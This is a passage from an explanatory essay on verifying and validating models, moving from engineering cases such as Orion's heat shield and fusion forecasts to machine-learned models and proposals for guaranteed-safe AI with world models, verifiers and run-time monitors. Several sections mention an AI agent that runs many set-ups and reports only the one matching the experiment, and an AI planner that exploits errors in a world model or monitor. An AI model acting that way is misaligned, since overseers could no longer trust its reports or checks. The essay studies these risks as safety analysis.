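R is the reliable theory, such as the conservation laws. The state u is what the model computes, here the ball's motion, and r describes the overall conditions, such as the height. The theory needs a quantity τ that it doesn't supply, here the drag. A less reliable sub-model τₘ supplies it, with fitted parameters θ and an error ε. The sub-model has its own conditions s, which can stay within the tested range even when r does not. In a building, for example, r includes the layout and the loads, while s for the material sub-model includes local strain and temperature.

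Where the error term goes also matters. Kennedy and O'Hagan add it to the model's output, so a correction fitted to fall times does not correct impact speeds. Oliver and colleagues put it inside the sub-model, where it affects every output, including unmeasured ones.

Whether the method works depends on the case. A bowling ball reaches about 33 m/s in a 60-metre fall and about 60 m/s in a 300-metre fall. That increase in height takes the drag formula far outside its tested range, and the drag coefficient of a smooth ball can change abruptly with speed.

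Oliver and colleagues tried the method on a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper. They had position measurements for masses of 1 and 2 and wanted the highest speed for a mass of 5. The simulated damper weakened as it warmed up, but their model gave it a constant strength. They considered three states of knowledge:

- If the engineer believes the model is exact, the fitted model misses several measurements by far more than the measurement error allows. The misses are small, but she can't explain them, so she has no basis for estimating the error at a mass of 5.
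- If she knows that the damper model is wrong but not why, she can widen the uncertainty to cover the data, but she still can't tell how the error will change with the mass.
- If she has noticed the damper getting warm, she can reason that a heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the damper's temperature and strength should vary less. The uncertainty fitted at a mass of 1 should then be more than wide enough at 5.

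They checked this reasoning by fitting the model separately to the data for a mass of 2. The model needed 44 percent less variation in damping, as expected, and the final prediction was consistent with the true speed. Two masses are weak evidence for a trend that has to continue up to a mass of 5. Still, the example shows that an engineer can extrapolate with an imperfect model if she knows why it is wrong.

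The argument can fail in two ways. First, the model may omit something important. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may not reveal this, because the available measurements may not respond to the missing effect. Second, engineers may describe the sub-model's tested range with the wrong variables. A softball can be within the tested range of size, density and speed but outside the tested range of roughness. The 2012 report found no rigorous definition of how "near" a new case is to the tested ones, and left that judgement largely to subject experts.

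The council recommends at least testing the extrapolation method on held-back data. For the falling balls, the team could fit the model to drops of up to 40 metres, then predict the drops from 60 metres. Under NASA's rules, the final prediction would also need a placard if it fell outside the model's permissible uses.

### Orion's heat shield before Artemis I

NASA's Orion capsule returns from the Moon at about 40,000 km/h. Its heat shield is covered in Avcoat, a material from the Apollo programme that chars and wears away as it heats up. According to the Space.com columnist David, workers used to fill 300,000 honeycomb cells with Avcoat by hand, but engineers now bond just under 200 blocks of it to a carbon-fibre skin. Experience with the older construction may therefore not apply to the new one.

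The Orion capsule made its first trip to the Moon, without a crew, on Artemis I in late 2022. During re-entry, the charred layer of its heat shield cracked and broke off in pieces at more than 100 places, although engineers had expected it to wear away gradually. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) warns that such debris could have disabled a parachute.

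NASA published the cause in December 2024. Orion had made a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises and then makes its final descent. Between the dips, the surface heated more slowly, but heat already stored in the Avcoat kept producing gas. This gas can escape through a porous char, which forms quickly at high heating rates. At the lower rates of the actual flight, the char formed too slowly, so pressure built up and cracked the material.

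NASA had tested the skip on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates. The milder heating in flight was outside the tested range and caused the damage, even though one might expect a shield that survives a severe test to survive a milder one.

The same flight exposed a similar gap in the model of the launch tower. NASA had focused its acoustic tests on frequencies above 150 hertz and recorded nothing below 20 hertz. For low frequencies, it relied mainly on data from the space shuttle, a different rocket. Vibrations between 6 and 8 hertz then forced open the doors of electrical cabinets. Repairs to the launch facilities cost more than $26 million, about five times the budget.

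### The decision to fly the same design

The evidence for NASA's explanation is fairly strong. Some patches of the Artemis I shield happened to be porous, and these didn't crack. Engineers ran 121 heating tests after the flight, and could produce the cracks on the ground once they had improved a test facility enough to reproduce the flight's heating. An independent team reviewed the work for three months and agreed on the cause.

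NASA already had a heat shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew. By this explanation, that shield was more vulnerable, because NASA had made its Avcoat even less porous to make the bonds easier to test (Krishna, 2026, *Artemis II's last test*). Replacing it would have delayed the mission, so NASA kept the shield and changed the re-entry path.

Press accounts of the new path conflict on the entry angle. Krishna quotes NASA's entry flight director, who describes a shorter skip and a "more gradual" entry, but Wall (2026), in *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*, writes that the capsule came in at a steeper angle. NASA's 2024 explanation doesn't settle this, because it mentions only "operational changes to entry", but it does show why a shorter skip would help. The cracks formed because heating slowed between the dips, and a shorter skip leaves less time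 for gas to build up. The aim was therefore more specific than sparing the shield from extreme heat, which is the impression both articles give.

The Inspector General had warned that a new path could make the char loss worse or introduce new failures. NASA therefore also analysed a much worse case, in which the shield loses an entire block of Avcoat. It calculated that the carbon-fibre structure would survive and the crew would return safely.

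Two former astronauts reviewed the evidence in January 2026 and reached different conclusions. Charles Camarda, a heat-shield specialist, argued that NASA didn't truly understand the cause because it had no validated model combining all the relevant physics. Danny Olivas agreed that the physics was incomplete, but he concluded from the analysis of a lost block that the flight was safe.

Camarda's objection is serious, since NASA could not reproduce every condition of re-entry on the ground. But NASA doesn't need to predict every crack accurately to decide whether to fly if the capsule can survive much worse damage than anyone expects. Olivas's position seems reasonable for that decision, provided the lost-block calculation is right. That calculation is also an extrapolation, because Artemis I lost pieces of char rather than whole blocks.

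### What Artemis II tested

Artemis II landed safely on 10 April 2026. In its first assessment, NASA reported that the heat shield had lost much less char than on Artemis I, in fewer and smaller pieces, and that the loss was consistent with ground tests done since Artemis I. The commander, Reid Wiseman, saw a little char loss at the shield's edge.

The safe landing is weak evidence about the model, because Artemis I also kept its cabin at about 24 °C even though the model of the char was wrong. Even if we ignore the change of path, after two successes in two flights we can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is above 22 percent.

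The condition of the shield is better evidence. Before the flight, Orion's programme manager had predicted some char loss, but less than on Artemis I. The shield was less porous than the earlier one, so the improvement can't be due to better material. This supports NASA's explanation of how the path affects cracking, but it doesn't show that a model can predict how many cracks will form or how deep they will go. The damage was also too slight to test the lost-block calculation. The flight did confirm that the margin was sufficient on this path.

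NASA planned to X-ray the shield and take samples over the summer. Comparing the results with predictions made before the flight would be a stronger test. Any extension of the model's domain of validation should be narrow, because NASA is switching to more porous Avcoat. Artemis III will stay in Earth orbit, so the new shield may first return from the Moon on Artemis IV, carrying a crew that has landed there.

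### Forecasting fusion ignition

The National Ignition Facility, a laser at Livermore, is a rare case where forecasts can be compared before and after researchers corrected them with data. Its 192 beams heat a small metal cylinder, and the resulting X-rays crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel. The laboratory now defines ignition as fusion releasing more energy than the laser delivers to the target.

Simulations for the first campaign, which ended in September 2012, predicted more than 10 megajoules of fusion energy. The best shots released a few kilojoules. The pressure at the centre of the fuel was only about two to three times too low, but the error in energy was much larger because ignition has a threshold above which fusion heats the fuel and causes more fusion.

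The simulations used reliable conservation laws, but their predictions were still wrong. Researchers had tested many of the sub-models on lasers with far less energy. Small flaws, including uneven compression and shell material mixing into the fuel, also mattered more than expected. Even after a shot in August 2021 released about 1.3 megajoules, attempts to repeat it released at most about half as much.

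By then, researchers were using data from earlier shots to correct the simulations. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears et al., 2025) describes a forecast that combined many simulations, a neural-network surrogate and Bayesian calibration to experimental data. The forecast gave a probability of ignition above 70 percent for the shot on 5 December 2022, in which the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and fusion released 3.15 megajoules.

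One success doesn't show that 70 percent was the right figure. A forecaster who had said 50 percent would have been only slightly more surprised, and telling the two forecasts apart reliably would take nearly 50 comparable shots. The forecast also required much less extrapolation than those for the first campaign. A similar shot in September 2022 had already released about 1.2 megajoules, and for December the team mainly made the compression more even. The correction was based on shots much like the one it predicted, so a forecast for a very different capsule would need new shots before it could be trusted as much.

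## Do these methods work for machine-learned models?

The forecast of fusion ignition relied partly on a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Such a network has no stated physical equations to solve, so engineers can't verify it in the usual way. They can check that the software does its arithmetic correctly, but that shows little about whether the weights are any good.

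*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) adapts the engineering methods to learned models in 16 recommendations. How much of the engineering approach still applies depends on what the learned model replaces.

| What the network does | What an engineer can verify | What validation has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates a simulation | That it agrees with the simulation on new inputs | That the simulation's error and the network's error together are tolerable |
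| Learns directly from measurements | That training recovers a known answer from artificial data | Almost everything |
| Supplies a term inside physical equations | The numerical error of the equations, and the network on its own | That the term is accurate in the conditions that arise, and that the combination works |

### What the network replaces

Jakeman and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates a Greenland glacier's speed from its thickness and the friction beneath it. The network was trained on data from a simulation that uses simplified equations for ice. Suppose the network agrees with that simulation to within 2 percent, but the simulation overestimates the glacier's speed by 10 percent. The network's speed is then about 8 to 12 percent too high, and comparing it with more runs of the simulation cannot reveal the simulation's own error. NASA warns that a surrogate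 has all the assumptions and limitations of the model it imitates, plus its own.

A network trained on measurements has no slower simulation to check it against and, unlike a physical model, no conservation laws to support its predictions in untested conditions. Many networks consist of units whose output is a straight line with one bend, so the whole network's output continues in a straight line beyond its last bend. Suppose one network learns a basketball's fall times from heights of up to 60 metres, another learns a bowling ball's, and both continue at the slope they have at 60 metres. For a fall of 300 metres, the basketball network predicts 16.1 seconds, close to the drag equation's 15.7, because the ball has almost reached a steady speed by 60 metres. The bowling-ball network predicts 10.9 seconds, compared with 8.6 from the drag equation. Both networks could fit their training data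 perfectly, so the fit doesn't show which prediction to trust.

The engineer could instead use a network only for the drag force and Newton's laws for the rest. She can then halve the time step to estimate the numerical error, as in any simulation. The basketball's speed also stays almost entirely within the range of the training data. Jakeman and colleagues report progress in estimating how large the errors of such hybrid models can be when they extrapolate, but purely learned models still need significant research.

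If engineers train the network in a hybrid model to make a coarse-mesh simulation match measurements, the network also learns to correct the numerical error of that mesh. On a finer mesh the correction no longer fits, and the results can become less accurate.

### What can stand in for mesh refinement

In a mesh study, theory predicts how fast the error should shrink as the mesh is refined. Jakeman and colleagues list three reasons why this kind of prediction rarely works for neural networks. Most networks have no known rate of convergence, there is no general procedure for enlarging a network as the data increase, and training can stall at weights that are better than nearby ones but not the best available.

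Suppose a neural network's error on new cases is 4.0 percent after training on 1,000 simulation runs and 2.0 percent after 4,000. Errors from random sampling often halve when the sample quadruples, so the engineer expects 1.0 percent after 16,000 runs but gets 1.7 percent. The cause could be a bug, a network that is too small or training that stalled, and the engineer can't tell which from the three error values. Gaussian processes and polynomial chaos expansions have better theory behind them, so engineers can learn more from a convergence test on those surrogates.

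Machine-learned models have a rough equivalent of the manufactured solution. The engineer gives a network random weights, uses it to generate artificial data, and trains a new network of the same design on those data. The new network could match the first exactly, so any remaining error comes from the training or the limited data. Jakeman and colleagues also want developers to repeat the training with different random starting weights and different samples of the data, then report how much the error varies.

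Most developers only measure the error on test data held out of training. Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient even as solution verification, because it doesn't show how the error depends on the amount of data or the size of the network. This test also isn't validation in the engineering sense if the test data come from the same conditions as the training data. For the glacier, they suggest adjusting the model to match measured surface speeds, then testing whether it predicts how the line where the ice begins to float has moved in recent years. But the decision may depend on the ice lost by 2100, for which there are no data.

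Published comparisons can also make learned models look better than they are. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning had outperformed standard methods for fluid equations. Of these papers, 79 percent used a weak version of the standard method for comparison. An engineer should check what a learned model was compared with before accepting a claimed advantage.

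### What NASA and the FDA ask for

With so little to verify, the evidence has to come mainly from the data. NASA's 2026 handbook advises engineers to assess the origin of the training data, the choices made in building and training the model, and its performance on validation data that are independent of the training data. Where applicable, it recommends evidence on several further points:

- whether there are enough data to fit every parameter with the confidence the application needs
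- whether the data cover off-nominal circumstances, such as faults and emergencies, as well as normal operation
- whether the model has picked up coincidental patterns
- whether the training data are "too clean", which would leave the model unable to handle noisy inputs
- whether the network's size suits the problem, since one that is too simple can't reproduce the system's behaviour and one that is too complex may fit coincidences

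The point about parameters doesn't apply literally to most neural networks. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the output, so no amount of data can determine each weight. Testing whether the predictions stay the same after retraining seems more useful.

Covering off-nominal circumstances depends on somebody thinking of them, so a training set could have the same kind of gap as Crater's tests.

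NASA also acknowledges that engineers may not be able to examine a commercial AI model or its training data in detail, which can make evaluation "difficult or impossible". For many models described as open, developers publish only the weights. If the training data are secret, an engineer can't confirm that her validation data are independent, because the developer may have trained the model on the same measurements. She can take new measurements after the developer has finished training, but these won't show which conditions the training data covered.

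The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) applies to AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, and office work that doesn't affect patients or study results. It takes the question of interest, context of use and model risk rating from V&V 40. The company then plans what evidence to gather, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures, and decides whether the model is adequate.

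The main change is that the company's plan describes the model, its data, its training and its evaluation, instead of the mesh refinement and similar work it would describe under V&V 40. The data should be relevant, meaning they include enough representative patients, and reliable, meaning they are accurate, complete and traceable. As in V&V 40, higher model risk calls for stronger evidence.

The draft also covers maintaining a model's credibility over the life of the drug. This matters more for a learned model than for most simulations, because its error can grow when the manufacturing process or the patients change.

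In summer 2026 the FDA still listed the document as a draft and "not for implementation". Companies have been submitting AI evidence without it for years. When the FDA proposed the framework, it had received more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016. The agency has since worked with the European Medicines Agency on the ten broader principles in *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, which also include a clear context of use and a risk-based approach.

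### A weather network without strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from a weather network's training data and tested whether it could forecast the strongest ones. The network, FourCastNet, calculates the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then repeats the step. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a physical model.

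Stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. In ERA5, a central pressure below 988 hectopascals corresponds roughly to Category 3 or higher, and one below 970 to Category 5, the strongest of the five categories. Sun and colleagues prepared five versions of the data for 1979 to 2015.

| Training data | Samples left out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
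| Randomly thinned | 25%, none with strong tropical storms | About the same |
| No strong storms | The 25% with a tropical pressure below 988 | Far too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | Only those with strong storms there | Much better than with no strong storms |
| None in the North Atlantic | Only those with strong storms there | Much better than with no strong storms |

They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, each from different random starting weights. They then forecast all 20 Category 5 storms in ERA5 from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

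In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. When the network was trained on the full or randomly thinned data, its forecasts placed this increase about a day too late, but almost all of them reached Category 5. With no strong storms in the training data, all 255 forecasts showed Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for the whole five days. The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the network predicted that it would weaken.

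A forecaster could not have detected this problem from the usual scores, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others for global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strongest cyclones. The spread of the 255 forecasts for Lee would also have been a poor indicator of their error, since they all predicted that the storm would stay well below Category 5.

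The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these didn't help because different physics drives them. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help, and forecasts for 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms were about as good as with the full data. This network's domain of validation is therefore narrower than the range of pressures in its training data, but it extends beyond the oceans whose strong tropical storms it was trained on.

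Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts for a balance between pressure and wind that approximately holds in real cyclones. The forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, even when the network was trained on the full training data. A network can therefore forecast a storm's strength fairly well while getting part of the physics wrong.

The randomly thinned data make the experiment unusually convincing, because they show that having fewer samples didn't cause the failure. But Sun and colleagues tested only one network and one kind of extreme weather. The gap between Category 2 storms in training and Category 5 storms in the test was also wide, so the experiment doesn't show how a network would handle a storm only slightly stronger than those in its training data.

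### What newer tests add

In April 2024 a storm dropped an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours over a square 100 km wide around Dubai. Two neural networks, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, although the most in their training data for that area was 33 mm.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute this success to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, some with even more rain. They retrained GraphCast after capping the rainfall of such storms outside Dubai at 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly. This shows that the rainfall forecast depended on data from other regions. The result is weaker evidence that GraphCast couldn't have learned to predict such heavy rain from milder storms, because the cap taught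 it that these storms never bring more than 30 mm, whereas the cyclone experiment only removed examples.

GraphCast also underestimated extreme rainfall similar to what was in its training data. For five storms with 90 to 100 mm of rain, its five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues partly attribute this to such networks smoothing out small features. A similar case in the training data is therefore not enough to place an extreme case inside the domain of validation.

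Results are better when strong storms stay in the training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three networks on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational networks improved on a conventional set of forecasts by a larger percentage near cyclones than worldwide. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a network trained partly on a cyclone database. Its developers report that it forecasts both track and strength better than leading conventional models. It has issued live forecasts since June 2025, so every new storm is a blind test, which few engineering models get.

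A model that performs well on average can still perform poorly in rare cases, so it should be validated separately on those cases if a decision depends on them. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) finds that the neural network Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than conventional models overall, but worse when a storm turned suddenly.

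### When an AI system runs the simulation

AI systems can also operate conventional simulations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes agents that break a goal into tasks, write and run software, inspect the intermediate results and change their plans. Such an agent could build a mesh, choose the loads, run a finite-element program and write the report. The program still solves stated equations, so its code verification remains valid, and the engineer mainly has to check how the agent used it.

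NASA's handbook says that assessments should address the effect on credibility when AI produces a model's inputs or automates part of the work. The most useful checks are probably the following:

- **Inputs.** The engineer traces every load, material property and unit to its source.
- **Numerical error.** The agent refines the mesh for each important result. This takes computing time but little of the engineer's, so there is less excuse for running a single mesh.
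- **Simple totals.** The engineer compares the output with a calculation on paper, like the one that could have exposed the error at Sleipner A.
- **A complete log.** The agent records every run, including those it discarded.

The log matters because an agent can try many set-ups overnight and report only the one that matches the experiment. If 50 independent set-ups each have a 5 percent chance of matching by luck, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will. To validate the result, the engineer needs measurements that the agent couldn't access.

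In drug manufacturing, the FDA insists that an authorised person in the company's quality unit review and clear any output from an AI agent. The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that the agency hasn't said how much review is enough. For a simulation, reading the final report would not be enough, because a wrong load or a clamp modelled as rigid may be visible only in the input files.

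## Could a world model be made credible enough for an AI safety guarantee?

When an AI agent runs a simulation, an engineer can check its inputs and refine its mesh. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want stronger assurance for AI systems that act in the world themselves. They argue that testers can find unsafe behaviour but can't show that none is left. Their proposal has three components:

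- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, for that specification in that world model

The system's outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

The proof holds only within the world model. In the gravity-only model, for example, we can prove that any ball dropped from 60 metres lands within 3.6 seconds, but a real basketball takes longer. In engineering terms, the proof is a kind of verification, and somebody still has to validate the world model.

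Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the program |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested on whether they give enough weight to models that scientists have written |
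| 3 | Models of cause and effect, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

These levels describe how people build and inspect a model, but not how closely it matches measurements. The test at level 2 compares models with other models. Level 3 rests on expert judgement, much like the FDA's "plausibility" category. Even at level 4, somebody has to measure the starting conditions and the properties of the materials. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include their uncertainty and the conditions in which they apply, but a high level, like a high maturity score, doesn't replace measuring a model's error.

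### How small the error has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound on the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose the verifier has proved that the system meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most e at each step. The system will then meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − e)ⁿ

| Error per step, e | Guarantee for 10,000 steps | Guarantee for 1,000,000 steps |
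|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | Almost 0 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

If the system makes one decision per second, a million steps take less than 12 days. Keeping the guarantee at 99 percent for that long requires an e of about 10⁻⁸.

The bound is conservative because it counts every model error as a violation of the specification, although many errors do no harm. A system with a guarantee of 37 percent may be much safer than the proof shows.

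Suppose engineers try to establish by testing alone that the error rate e is no higher than 10⁻⁸. If the true rate is 10⁻⁸, the chance of seeing no errors in N independent tests is (1 − 10⁻⁸)ᴺ, which falls to 5 percent when N is about 3 × 10⁸. The engineers therefore need about 300 million tests without an error to be 95 percent confident. At one test per second, that takes nine and a half years. A hundred copies of the system could finish in five weeks, but they would not reveal errors that occur only under conditions the tests leave out.

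In the proposal, Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the same arithmetic, that record gives only 63 percent confidence in the conclusion, and reaching 95 percent takes three million safe miles. They add that the result may stop holding if people start to drive more aggressively around such cars.

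### What else could support such a figure

Well-tested theory is the best alternative to brute-force testing. Engineers can trust that a particular robot arm obeys the conservation of energy without testing it 300 million times, because every other test of that law is also evidence. But they can rely on theory only for the parts of the model it covers, and it rarely covers friction, wear or human behaviour.

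Redundancy is another way to arrive at a very small failure probability. If two independent sensors each miss an obstacle one time in 10,000, both miss it one time in 10⁸, and about 30,000 failure-free tests of each sensor are enough to support the individual rates. The combined rate is much less certain because it depends on the sensors being independent. If just 1 percent of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as fog, the combined rate rises to about one in a million, a hundred times higher.

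Engineers can also shorten the period that each proof covers. If e is one in a million, the guarantee for 10,000 steps is 99 percent. But over a hundred such periods in a row, it falls to 37 percent unless the engineers find and correct errors in the model between periods.

The argument for a small e may be wrong. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that e is really 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁸. The guarantee for a million steps then falls from 99 to about 96 percent, and a better proof can't raise it. Such doubt is realistic, since NASA once greatly underestimated the risk of a fatal shuttle crash.

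### A power grid, a laboratory robot and an AI that deals with people

The credibility of an engineering simulation depends on several conditions. One that engineers seldom have to think about is that the system they are modelling doesn't search for the model's errors. The table gives a rough judgement of how far these conditions would hold for three uses of AI.

| Condition | Power grid controller | Laboratory robot | AI that deals with people |
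|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow context of use | Yes, such as keeping the frequency within limits | Yes, for a fixed list of tasks | No, people can ask about anything |
| Referent | Circuit theory and records from the grid | Repeated trials in the same room | Past conversations, often with unknown consequences |
| Known domain of validation | Mostly, except for rare combinations of failures | Yes, if engineers control the room | No clear boundary |
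| Measurable margins | Yes, such as spare capacity | Yes, such as force and distance | No agreed unit of harm |
| No search for the model's errors | Only if the controller has few options and attackers can't reach it | Only if the robot follows simple plans | No, both the AI and its users may search |

The grid controller is closest to ordinary engineering. Its designers can ask a precise question, such as whether the grid stays stable when one power station fails, and operators have measured many such disturbances. Large blackouts are rare, so there is much less evidence about them.

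What engineers need to model depends on the robot's task. If it only moves sealed vials, they need a model of its motion, and they can limit its speed and force. If it also chooses which chemicals to mix, they need to know what every permitted mixture might produce.

An AI that deals with people meets almost none of the conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice is harmful can depend on many different facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. People may also respond differently once they are used to the system, so even a good record of past conversations can go out of date.

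The last condition matters more as AI systems become more capable. The air flowing over a wing doesn't respond to errors in the engineer's model, but an AI that searches for good plans can find such errors without intending to. Suppose a world model wrongly approves one in a million randomly chosen plans. If an AI generates a million such plans, there is a 63 percent chance that the model wrongly approves at least one. If the model's error also makes that plan look faster or cheaper, the AI is likely to choose it.

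Human designers can run into a mild form of this problem, as they did at Sleipner A when they saved weight on walls whose load the program had underestimated. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same effect in safety specifications, calling it Goodhart's law. A stand-in for "harm" may work well in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it.

The bound still holds when the AI searches for plans, but e must then be the error rate for the plans it selects. Testing the model on randomly chosen plans, even 300 million of them, doesn't measure that rate.

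### The proponents' replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of rules. He doubts that anyone could collect good enough data on the starting conditions even with such rules. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact.

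Her main answer is to use conservative models that allow a whole set of behaviours. A model that only requires a temperature to stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in the same way. Suppose a robot needs 0.3 seconds to stop and engineers assume that a person nearby may move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The person can cover at most 0.6 metres in that time, so the robot must start braking while the gap between them is still greater than 0.6 metres plus its own stopping distance. The engineers don't have to predict where the person will go, but the assumed maximum speed is still a claim about the world, and it would be wrong if the person ran.

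This approach is much less useful for conversation. A person might do something harmful after almost any piece of advice, so a model that allows every human reaction would make the verifier reject nearly everything. Excluding some reactions requires evidence that people won't have them. In a comment on Ammann's post, a critic asked how anyone could build such a conservative model of human psychology. Another called the idea of useful models of this kind "risible". That seems too harsh for the robot but fair for the conversation, at least until somebody shows how to build such a model.

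Proponents also want the guarantee to include uncertainty about the model. Dickson accused them of promising failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that they seek a quantified limit on the probability of harm. That is a more reasonable goal, but someone has to estimate the probability that the model is wrong. A calculation can look good because someone overlooked an error, as happened with the ratios of margin to uncertainty for nuclear weapons.

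Run-time monitoring is a further defence. While the system operates, a monitor compares observations with the model, and a simpler backup controller takes over if they disagree. In one version that Ammann describes, engineers only have to check, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still return the system to safety, rather than prove that the main controller is always safe. If the monitor catches 99 percent of model errors in time and the backup always works, an error rate of one in a million has the same effect as a rate of one in 100 million without monitoring.

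The monitor checks the assumption on which the guarantee depends, so it is useful even to someone who believes they have a guarantee. The critic who dismissed conservative models liked monitoring but thought it would be pointless for such a person. A more serious limit is that the error has to show up in the observations before it does harm. The system also needs a safe state to return to. A robot can usually stop, and a grid controller can hand over to a simpler controller, though it can't just switch itself off. An AI can't take back dangerous instructions it has already given somebody.

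Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Contact between the ball and the soft rubber was the hardest part to model, but approximating it with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. She notes that the approximation has no certified limit on its error, though a monitor could detect when the ball's motion departs from it. A safety guarantee needs such a limit, but the robot can manage without one because losing a point does no harm.

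Proponents also suggest starting with bounded tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs very little biology. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version that would reject any sequence someone could use to make a harmful substance, and would need a model linking molecular structure to disease. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, describes biological modelling on that scale as "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes formally verified software, but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

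Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. He shows, for example, that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a proponent had already answered a similar argument by saying that designers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design their systems to be verifiable. This answer works for programs but not for the weather or the people around the system, because designers can't redesign them.

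Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong with every approved plan.

Their most general reply is that every method of making AI safe assumes something about the world, and a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. This is right, and it is an advantage because other people can then test or dispute the assumptions. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and a precise guarantee can inspire more trust than the evidence for its world model warrants. A warning placard like NASA's would help prevent this.

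### What exists in late 2026

The best results so far are in software, where the world model can be small. In a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers equipped real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, with formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. But even in software, the model can be incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

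The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. The programme has since changed considerably, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page and funding documents.

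| Part of the programme | Original plan | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs, mainly for controlling physical systems | A broader open-source toolkit that also covers software and hardware |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation to develop the AI | Cancelled, with the money going to the tools |
| Applications | Physical systems such as energy networks | Cybersecurity first, with £22 million for eight projects |

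In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI companies were advancing so fast that he expected that many of the capabilities the programme needed would arrive anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She now directs the programme, which ends in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it.

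The new cybersecurity teams have to prove key properties of production-grade software under "clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team then attacks the result. This resembles a validation experiment, because the attackers may find something the model left out. They also deliberately search for the model's errors, so the attack tests the model against an adversary, which ordinary engineering tests such as wind tunnel experiments don't do.

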